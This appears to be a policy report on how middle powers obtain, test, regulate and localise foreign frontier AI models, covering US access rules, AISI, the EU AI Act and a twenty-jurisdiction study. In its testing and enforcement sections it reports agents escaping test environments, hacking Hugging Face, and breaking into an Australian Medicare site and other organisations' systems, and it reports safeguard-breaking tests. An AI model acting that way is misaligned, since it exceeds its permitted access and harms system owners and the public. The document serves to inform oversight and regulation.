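Americans have better routes to the most capable restricted models. Since 30 November, American public-sector security teams that pass verification have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's separate government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Trump's order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States get such tools, but it does not mention allied governments.

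| | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the system covers | Models above the NSA's threshold for cyber skills | The threshold and the tests, which are secret |
| Who can become a partner | Operators of critical infrastructure are the order's main concern; a G7 source mentioned countries and companies | The criteria, and whether a whole government can qualify |
| Who decides | Labs and officials together, under the order; the government, according to CNBC's sources | Which office has the last word |
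| How long it takes | The government can have a model for up to 30 days before partners get it | Any deadline for answering an applicant |
| What a rejected applicant can do | The order gives nobody a right to enforce in court | Whether officials give reasons or reconsider |

The detailed framework would presumably fill some of these gaps. The White House finished it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large American companies had already read it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wanted it published, and that officials had shown it to few open-source developers. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that nobody outside the administration could explain how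 the trusted partner programme worked, though many American companies wanted to join. Foreign applicants are unlikely to know more.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public criteria for trusted partners. The federation also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centres check the tests and that NIST, the American standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The federation was thinking mainly of American companies, but such criteria would help allies more, since a Danish grid operator does the same job as one in Ohio.

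### Security and predictable rules

There is a serious security case for a short list that officials control. Every organisation with access to Mythos is another place where an intruder could steal a password and use the model. Intelligence agencies know about foreign break-ins that labs are unaware of, so they may have good but secret reasons to refuse an applicant that looks respectable. Publishing the NSA's tests would let developers train models to score just below the threshold. If someone finds a way to unlock a public model completely, the government needs to act within hours.

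Allies argue that they should have access because they run much of the same software as the Americans. A flaw in a widely used router is as dangerous in Rotterdam as in New Jersey, and an attacker who gets into an ally's network may find a way into an American one. Defenders also have little time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos, possibly without safeguards, within 6 to 12 months, and the first 6 months ended on 2 December. A foreign utility that waits three months for approval loses between a quarter and half of the 6-to-12-month head start.

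China's progress makes delays in access more dangerous. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and attackers can use them without anyone's permission. If Washington keeps allies waiting for half a year, some will face attackers with tools as good as their own. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that restrictions will push countries to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. Few can afford to build one, so most would end up using Chinese models.

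The two cases conflict less than the argument in Ankara suggested. Allies need to know who can apply, how long an answer takes and what would make Washington withdraw access, but they don't need to see the secret tests. The United States already provides most of this information for chips in the Emirates, where it has a published list of approved buyers and a deadline for decisions on new ones. A similar rule for models would do little harm to security.

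Publishing governments' rights to a model would weaken American bargaining power. Washington has traded chip access for investment, the removal of Chinese equipment and help in a war, and a government with published rights to a model would have less reason to offer any of these. That may explain the secrecy better than security does, although no official has said so. Allies have a stronger case for criteria and deadlines than for advance notice of a shutdown, because nobody can promise notice in an emergency. They could more realistically ask for a written reason and a review date soon afterwards. Lutnick's letter of 12 June appears to have provided neither.

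### Models that labs may not release at all

A partnership can give a middle power access to a lab's best model only if the lab is willing to share that model outside the company. In November 2026, Axios reported that labs have stronger models that they may keep internal.

If a lab gives no partners access to a model, a middle power cannot negotiate to become one. It could still buy some of what the model produces, such as repaired software or a new drug, but it would depend on the lab for finished results, and its own officials would have no way to learn what the model can do. The American government would probably know much more, because Anthropic has promised it early access to models that advance national-security capabilities. That promise applies only ahead of a broad release, however, so if the lab never plans one, even the American government may have to rely on what the company chooses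 to tell it.

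## Testing and regulating models made abroad

A government that obtains a foreign model still has to find out what the model can do and how it fails. The lab has run its own tests, but it wants to sell the model, and it decides which results to publish. An independent check requires early access, a version of the model without safeguards, computing power, skilled testers and a right to act on the results. Britain has the first four, as long as the labs agree. The European Union has the legal right to act but far fewer testers.

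### What an independent test requires

Testers need access to a model before its release, because a later warning would reach people who already rely on it. Labs seldom give them much time. Schwab and colleagues cite outside evaluators who complain that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. If the public version refuses to write a computer attack, they cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is only blocked from using it. They can measure the skill with a version that never refuses, then test how well the safeguards work on the public version.

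A closed model usually runs on the lab's own servers during a test, but for an open-weight model the government has to supply the chips. Kimi K3 needs at least 24 H200s, which would cost about $1,700 a day at $3 an hour each. Testing for rare failures costs more because it takes many runs. If a model behaves well in ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At one failure per 1,000 answers, the public advice service described earlier could still give 10,000 bad answers a day.

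Good testers are scarcer than chips. They must be able to build a realistic network for the model to attack, or know enough virology to judge whether an answer would help someone make a bioweapon. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year. According to Stan, Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but Anthropic spends more than AISI's annual budget on compute and infrastructure in a day.

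### What AISI has found and changed

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the leading labs agreed at a summit that November to let governments test models before release. No law requires them to do so. AISI tests what the companies submit and cannot order them to change anything.

AISI's testing has still led developers to change their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that AISI had found a general way around its safeguards, which led the company to restructure them rather than patch the individual flaw. OpenAI wrote the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to fixes. Both companies like to look cooperative, but they had little reason to report flaws that did not exist. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the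 time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

Other tests measure what a model can do. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to cross the institute's 32-step simulated network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Without that result, other governments would have had to rely solely on Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous for general sale.

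Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A government that wants to test agents therefore needs machines it can isolate from the internet and a plan for notifying anyone affected by its tests.

### When Washington asked the labs to wait

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. On 24 September Politico reported the likely reason, which was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

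A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. Wanting a few weeks for repairs was reasonable, since Mythos Preview had found flaws in classified American systems within hours. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless the policy began with the executive order of June 2026.

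On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that labs could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No official publicly explained the change. One possible reason is that AISI is useful to the Americans, who had tested Kimi K3 jointly with it that summer.

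Britain's access had lasted because it suited the labs and both governments. When the US government changed its mind, Anthropic appears to have complied with a request that had no clear legal force. Britain had no enforceable agreement and nobody to appeal to. Britain has one of the closest intelligence relationships with the United States, so other middle powers should expect less.

A British testing law would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could ban the sale of a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. Such a law gives a government leverage over models that a lab wants to sell in its country, but very little over the restricted models that worry the government most.

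### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document how it built the model, give information about the model to firms that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

The law places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a company can contest this. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The threshold is a tenth of the one that defines a frontier developer, and Mistral's 3,000 H200s would pass it in about 39 days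 at full speed. A European company too small to count as a frontier developer may therefore have the same duties as OpenAI.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter state in advance which risks they would not accept, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act but can choose how to comply.

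The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models"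 in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work against a model that runs on its developer's servers but would do little about an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

The office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. The office can hire outside evaluators, and METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

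### The first test of the Act

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents. That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

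*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and the agents were being tested. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting outside the laboratory, even if its developer did not intend it to. The Commission has the better argument about the law's purpose, but the companies may have the better one about its wording, since the drafters were thinking of deliberate field trials. If the companies win, the EU could regulate a model only once it was on the market, although some of the worst incidents so far happened before that point.

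### What American pressure has changed

American officials have attacked the EU's digital rules since early 2025, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over them. The EU's clearest retreat since then has been to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. These will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

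The rules on general-purpose models, which affect American labs most, became enforceable on schedule. Pressure from Washington may have made it easier to agree to delay the high-risk rules, but it did not remove the general-purpose rules, which Washington had most reason to dislike. It may have had more effect on a smaller change in the amending law that delayed the high-risk rules. That law also deleted the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on everyone, which suits a company like Meta.

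### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues looked for comparable duties in all twenty of their middle-power jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in the original texts, using AI tools to help extract provisions. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded each area where a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

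The search found 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of the four areas, but only 85 provisions (22%) were binding. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 let organisations test themselves.

Only two binding provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require developers to test their models. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings count both. South Korea's law covers fewer models than the EU's because it applies only to those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and adds two further conditions.

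| | Main approach to testing | Binding duty on developers to test | Binding duty on developers to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers test; the AI Office can check | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Developers test | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | AISI tests what labs submit | No | No |
| Japan | Ministries check what they buy | No | No |
| Singapore | Government publishes test methods | No | No |
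| Australia | Public bodies assess what they adopt | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank guidance tells banks to have AI suppliers reviewed | No | No |

The researchers recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long guideline can have a higher count than a short law. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU rank first. They left out defence and national security.

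The table shows what texts require, not what people do. A Japanese expert said that companies read ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance would risk its licence. The table therefore probably understates the pressure on banks and government suppliers. It is a better guide to the position of the labs, which mostly have no such regulator abroad. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU lets that body act on what it finds.

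### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It read some of the site's program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

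Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
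| The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

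Australia had no binding rule requiring an AI developer to report such an incident. Its ordinary breach rules mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data were affected, and Services Australia could not report a break-in it did not know about.

The EU's law comes closer to an answer, because it requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. If Australia had had that rule and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August instead of 10 September. The prime minister's office would still have waited more than two months, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done. Australia would therefore also need to require labs to monitor their agents.

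A sensible rule would require the lab to tell both the system's owner, who can repair it, and a national cyber agency that answers at all hours. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, presumably to American officials. If labs told only their own government, Australia would depend on Washington to pass the news on. The EU has not solved this problem either. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

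Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### Do access deals weaken safety rules?

Some fear that a government wanting chips, investment or early access will not risk offending its suppliers. It could put off new legislation without repealing anything, and few voters would notice. Britain fits this account best. In 2024 its governing party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and the next year the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed them to stay in step with the Trump administration. By July 2026 Britain had twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI, none of which placed a duty on the company that builds a model.

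Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. The Emirates have no duty to report serious AI incidents, but they had none before their chip deals either. A Canadian expert interviewed for the twenty-jurisdiction study said Canada was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it wanted to commercialise AI, but a country can want that without any deal.

The opposing view is that a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules. Companies around the world rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's 2018 privacy law, because running two systems would have cost more. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether this will happen again with AI. Christoph argues that it mostly will not, because a lab can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a model safer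 for Europe makes it safer for everyone.

Labs can limit some EU duties to Europe, such as publishing a summary of training data, while others, such as better protection against theft of the weights, benefit every customer. The EU's market gives it some power over labs. Most of the big American labs signed the Code, and the AI Office can fine them for withholding information. But the EU has not yet forced a lab to change a model. Labs can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, and no government can use the size of its market to obtain a model that Washington has ordered a lab to keep in the United States.

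A smaller country acting alone cannot regulate AI developers as the EU does. Kenya's draft law would place demanding duties on developers, but a lab would lose little by ignoring it or leaving. Smaller countries do better by setting conditions on government purchases, as Japan does. Japanese ministries must check generative AI before they put it into use and again after a major update, and a supplier that fails the check loses the sale. Several countries could agree on one set of conditions, so that a lab would have to do the work of meeting them only once.

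Purchasing rules cannot replace law, however. Nobody in Australia had bought the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so no contract could have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

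## Adapting foreign models to local languages, laws and values

A foreign model can pass its safety tests and still fit the buyer's country badly. It may write stilted Arabic, quote another country's tax law or describe a border in a way the government rejects. How much the buyer can change depends on its level of access to the model.

### What a buyer can change

The cheapest method is to send the model written instructions with every question. A ministry with API access can tell it to reply in Egyptian Arabic and always mention the deadline for appeals. The ministry can also add retrieval, in which a program searches a library of local documents and attaches the relevant passages. Retrieval suits law especially well because staff can replace a repealed statute in the library the same day, whereas the model's training data ends at a fixed date. The extra cost is small, since the earlier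 estimate for a public advice service already allowed 8,000 tokens per question, enough for a page of instructions and several pages of law.

Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on examples of good answers. A customer of a closed model uploads the examples, and the supplier trains the model on its own servers. In 2025 OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, so training on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the set, cost $375. Writing the examples costs far more, because at ten minutes each they would take one person about a year.

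A government that holds a model's weights can continue the training itself, on billions of words instead of thousands of examples. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on the newest Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, is the best public record of how to do this. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the models with Inception42 and Cerebras, an American chip company. The developers started from the university's own open-weight K2 Horizon models, but another country could follow the same steps with any open weights it is free to modify.

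The team first trained each model on 201.5 billion tokens. Only 19% of these were natural Arabic from the web and literature, because good Arabic text is scarce. Another 44% were translated or machine-written material, including Arabic dialects and the Latin-letter spelling that people use in text messages. A quarter came from the base model's earlier training data, to keep the models from forgetting English, coding and reasoning. The team then fine-tuned the models and rewarded them for correct answers to checkable problems.

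Computing is a small part of the cost. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. The largest Jais 3 model has 375 billion weights but uses only about 24 billion per token, so training on the 201.5 billion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²² operations. H200 chips running at a third of their full speed would take about 24,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at $3 an hour. That excludes failed runs, the later stages and the cost of producing the data. The Jais 3 report credits 17 people with work on the data and seven with the training, some with both.

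The training raised the models' average scores in Arabic by 9 to 35 points but weakened some other abilities. The largest model scored worse than its base model on four of the seven AI agent tests that both took, and no better on the other three. In one experiment, the reward stage also made a model 4 to 7 points less likely to refuse harmful requests hidden in longer passages. A government that retrains a model therefore has to repeat the safety tests.

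Continued training does not remove all foreign influence. The Jais team used the Chinese model GLM-5 to translate conversations into dialects, and used trajectories from another Chinese model, MiniMax-M3, to teach its model office work. In the base model's old data, the team found and deleted 27,120 replies in which the assistant claimed to be a different model, usually ChatGPT. Other text from foreign models is harder to recognise.

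| | Instructions and retrieval | Fine-tuning on the supplier's servers | Continued training of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Language, format, facts at hand | Dialect, tone, habits of answering | Also vocabulary, local knowledge and, with the right data, expressed values |
| Leaves in place | Everything the model has learned, and the supplier's rules | Most knowledge, and the supplier's rules | Parts of the original training that nobody has found |
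| What the buyer keeps if the supplier leaves | The instructions and documents | The examples | The model |

### Measuring fit with local values

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of people in dozens of countries, and calculating how far its answers are from those of the country's people. In an invented example, researchers ask a model 100 times whether it agrees with a survey statement, first without naming the country and then naming it.

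| Answer | People in the country | Model, question alone | Model, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Agree | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Disagree | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the columns:

½ × (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.40

So 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the country's. But this measure ignores order, and treats a switch from "strongly agree" to "agree" like a switch to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. To calculate it, add up the shares from the top of the table, compare the running totals after each answer except the last, and divide by the number of steps between the two extremes, here three. The running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90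 for the people and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70 for the model:

(0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.30

Naming the country reduces the distance to 0.08. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) calls this improvement of 0.22 directional alignment.

Real studies often record only one answer per question, which inflates the distance. If the model in the example always answered "agree", its distance would be 0.27, and no other single answer would give a smaller one. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer per question for each prompt and found average distances of 0.27 to 0.37. Much of that distance may only reflect disagreement among a country's own people, so changes between prompts are more informative than the distances themselves.

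Surveys also have gaps. The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey covered neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia, although their governments are among those that talk most about local values. The Arab Opinion Index, which *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used alongside it, interviewed 33,300 people in 14 Arab countries, including Saudi Arabia but not the UAE. A national average can also hide the views of large minorities. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticises researchers for treating Arabs as one culture, and reporting a single "Arabic" score makes the same mistake.

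A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it behaves. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, note that direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-trained replies. They turned the questions into practical dilemmas and measured how likely three open models were to choose each option. They could also shift those choices by adjusting the models' internal signals, but changing one kind of value also changed others. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) reports that models that score well on standard Arabic tests often make mistakes about etiquette and religion.

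### Whose values the models express

Most of the early research tested models that have since been replaced. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an influential study of five GPT models, all of which gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries, but the default remained Western.

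Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models on 101 survey questions, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They asked each question in the local language, then added that the user came from the country, then told the model to role-play a person from there. Finally, they asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table leaves out the role-play prompt. A positive number means that the model's answers moved towards those of local people.

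| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Prediction of a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language barely brought the models' answers closer to local opinion. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict local opinion closed about a fifth of its gap. So the models contain more information about local opinion than their ordinary answers show, at least on religion, gender roles and work. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy.

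An earlier survey study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), concluded that the language of the prompt can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. This may conflict less than it seems with the 2026 experiment, where changing the language also moved the answers, by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but about as often away from local people's views as towards them. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that even a Chinese company's models stayed closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones.

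*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured political leanings from models' writing, without surveys. Eleven models from five countries wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, topic and language, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. Software then placed the neutral passages on a line between the two sides to show which side they leaned towards.

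Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. Models from France, China, Canada and South Korea followed much the same pattern as the American ones. But only 12% of the total variation was systematic, and the rest came from how the researchers worded the request. A ministry that tries one question in two languages will therefore mostly be measuring the effect of its own phrasing. It should use at least ten wordings and compare the averages, as the researchers did. The effect of language also changed from topic to topic, so a developer cannot correct for it with one adjustment per language. Some of that effect may come from the translations, because every model received the same translated prompts.

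### Arabic models against the frontier

Several state-backed groups in the Gulf build Arabic models. Abu Dhabi has Jais, the reasoning model K2 Think, and Falcon, which the government's Technology Innovation Institute develops. Saudi Arabia's national data authority, SDAIA, started ALLaM, which HUMAIN now offers through its chat app. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tested it in the app and rated it among the most capable Arabic-centred models.

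*Jais 3* gives the broadest comparison. It first removed 5.3% of 69,168 test questions because three frontier models all flagged them as faulty. One translated problem asked how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The answer key was based on 26 letters, but Arabic has 28.

| Test in Arabic, % | Jais 3 (375B) | ALLaM (7B) | Falcon-H1 (34B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
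|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and university exams | 89 | 71 | 74 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| Arab culture | 90 | 78 | 80 | 91 | 90 | 94 |
| UAE law | 71 | 61 | 63 | 71 | 77 | 81 |
| Arabic-specific writing instructions | 94 | 19 | 32 | 81 | 63 | 84 |
| Office tasks with Arabic files | 64 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 76 | 96 |

The Emirati model Jais 3 scores far higher than the older Arabic models, although the comparison leaves out the larger ALLaM and the Arabic version of Falcon-H1. Its clearest lead over the American models is on writing instructions, a test that the Jais team designed. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Jais 3 on Emirati law, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which is a twelfth the size of Jais 3, matches it on culture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap to the frontier is probably wider now than in the table.

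The largest Jais 3 model can decline to answer instead of guessing, which a public service might value. When it did not answer a factual question in Arabic correctly, it declined 77% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered far fewer questions correctly, and with less thinking time it guessed like the other models. Declining is still useful when the model is combined with retrieval, because the software can then look up the missing answer.

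### Indian and European models

Training a model on local languages may not bring it closer to local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones from families such as GPT, Llama and Gemma. The Indian models matched Indians' survey answers no better than the global ones did, and the average American respondent matched them more closely than any Indian model. In some cases the extra training made the match worse. When 115 people wrote with AI suggestions, both kinds of model pushed their writing towards Western or exoticised versions of Indian life. The models tested predate Sarvam's larger ones, and the study tested values and customs more than command of Hindi or Tamil.

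*NileChat* (2025) had more success in Egypt and Morocco. Its developers had a larger model write texts in the voices of invented local people with local values, then trained a small model on them. The small model's answers moved closer to survey answers on most subjects, though not on religion in Morocco. The difference suggests that a model does not learn a country's values just by learning its language, and that developers have to train for those values on purpose, which requires someone to decide what they are.

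Mistral's appeal to Europe is partly cultural. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that models shape how people understand the world and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. The experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues gives this argument little support, because the developer's country mattered much less than the language of the prompt. Mistral also offers less of a language advantage than Jais, because American models already have plenty of French text to learn from. The stronger argument for Mistral is control of the weights, which any open model provides.

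### ChatGPT for a government

The UAE is also having a closed frontier model adapted. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were fine-tuning ChatGPT for the UAE government. The version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. In November Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with OpenAI covering government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Abu Dhabi is also building its own models, and the university published Jais 3 the same month.

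OpenAI set out its limits on localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the day Albergotti's story appeared. Under these limits, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI promises that if local law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will state in each affected reply what kind of information is missing and why. It also promises to mark anything it adds. Its first example was an uncontroversial pilot for students in Estonia that uses the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

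These promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT, which remains available in the UAE. Only OpenAI's "red lines" clearly apply to a version for government staff, as in the Emirati case. The red lines forbid persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. An assistant that quietly describes every government policy in favourable terms might break none of them, depending on how OpenAI interprets "manipulation". As worded in OpenAI (2025), the company's published rules also let localisation override other principles where the law requires it.

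### Who decides what the local values are

Supporters of national models argue that using a foreign model without adapting it is also a political choice, because an assistant that millions of pupils and officials use every day carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, which its users never voted on. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) connects this fear to the way empires suppressed local languages and knowledge. In its South Korean example, GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. This answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models.

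That example is ambiguous evidence of foreign influence, because Japan does claim the islands. A model that denied this would fit official policy better but leave Korean users less well informed. The writing experiment in India is better evidence, because the suggestions changed what people wrote without anyone asking for it.

The opposing worry is that the customer for a localised model is usually a government, and the contract will specify what the ministry wants, whatever surveys show about what Egyptians or Emiratis think. The danger is greatest where people cannot safely contradict the official version and surveys are also missing. Yew and colleagues also cite the concern that governments can use digital sovereignty as cover for tighter control.

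*Jais 3* includes a test with questions about repression, human rights and disputed events in the Arab world. Every reply gets one score from a government's point of view and another from the opposition's. A model that repeated official positions would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

| Model | Acceptable to governments | Acceptable to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 (375B), UAE | 98.7% | 99.6% |
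| Fanar 2 (27B), Qatar | 75.1% | 94.4% |
| ALLaM (7B), Saudi Arabia | 61.1% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B), United States | 97.3% | 99.3% |

None of the state-backed models shows a pattern of speaking for governments, and Fanar's answers offend governments far more often than they offend opponents. But the test counts both balanced answers and refusals to take a position as acceptable to both sides, and the published scores don't separate them. Jais 3 could therefore have reached 99% by explaining both views or by declining to discuss them, and only the first would help a citizen who wants to know about a political trial.

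Nobody has published a similar test of the Emirati government's ChatGPT. A simple test would be to ask the local and global versions the same few hundred sensitive questions, each in ten wordings, and publish the replies that differ. This would catch a slanted tone, which notices about missing content do not. Outsiders would need OpenAI or Abu Dhabi to give them access, but they can test Jais 3 without permission because the university released the weights from each stage of training. Those weights also let them check at which stage an answer changed.

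## Keeping chips and capabilities from reaching third parties

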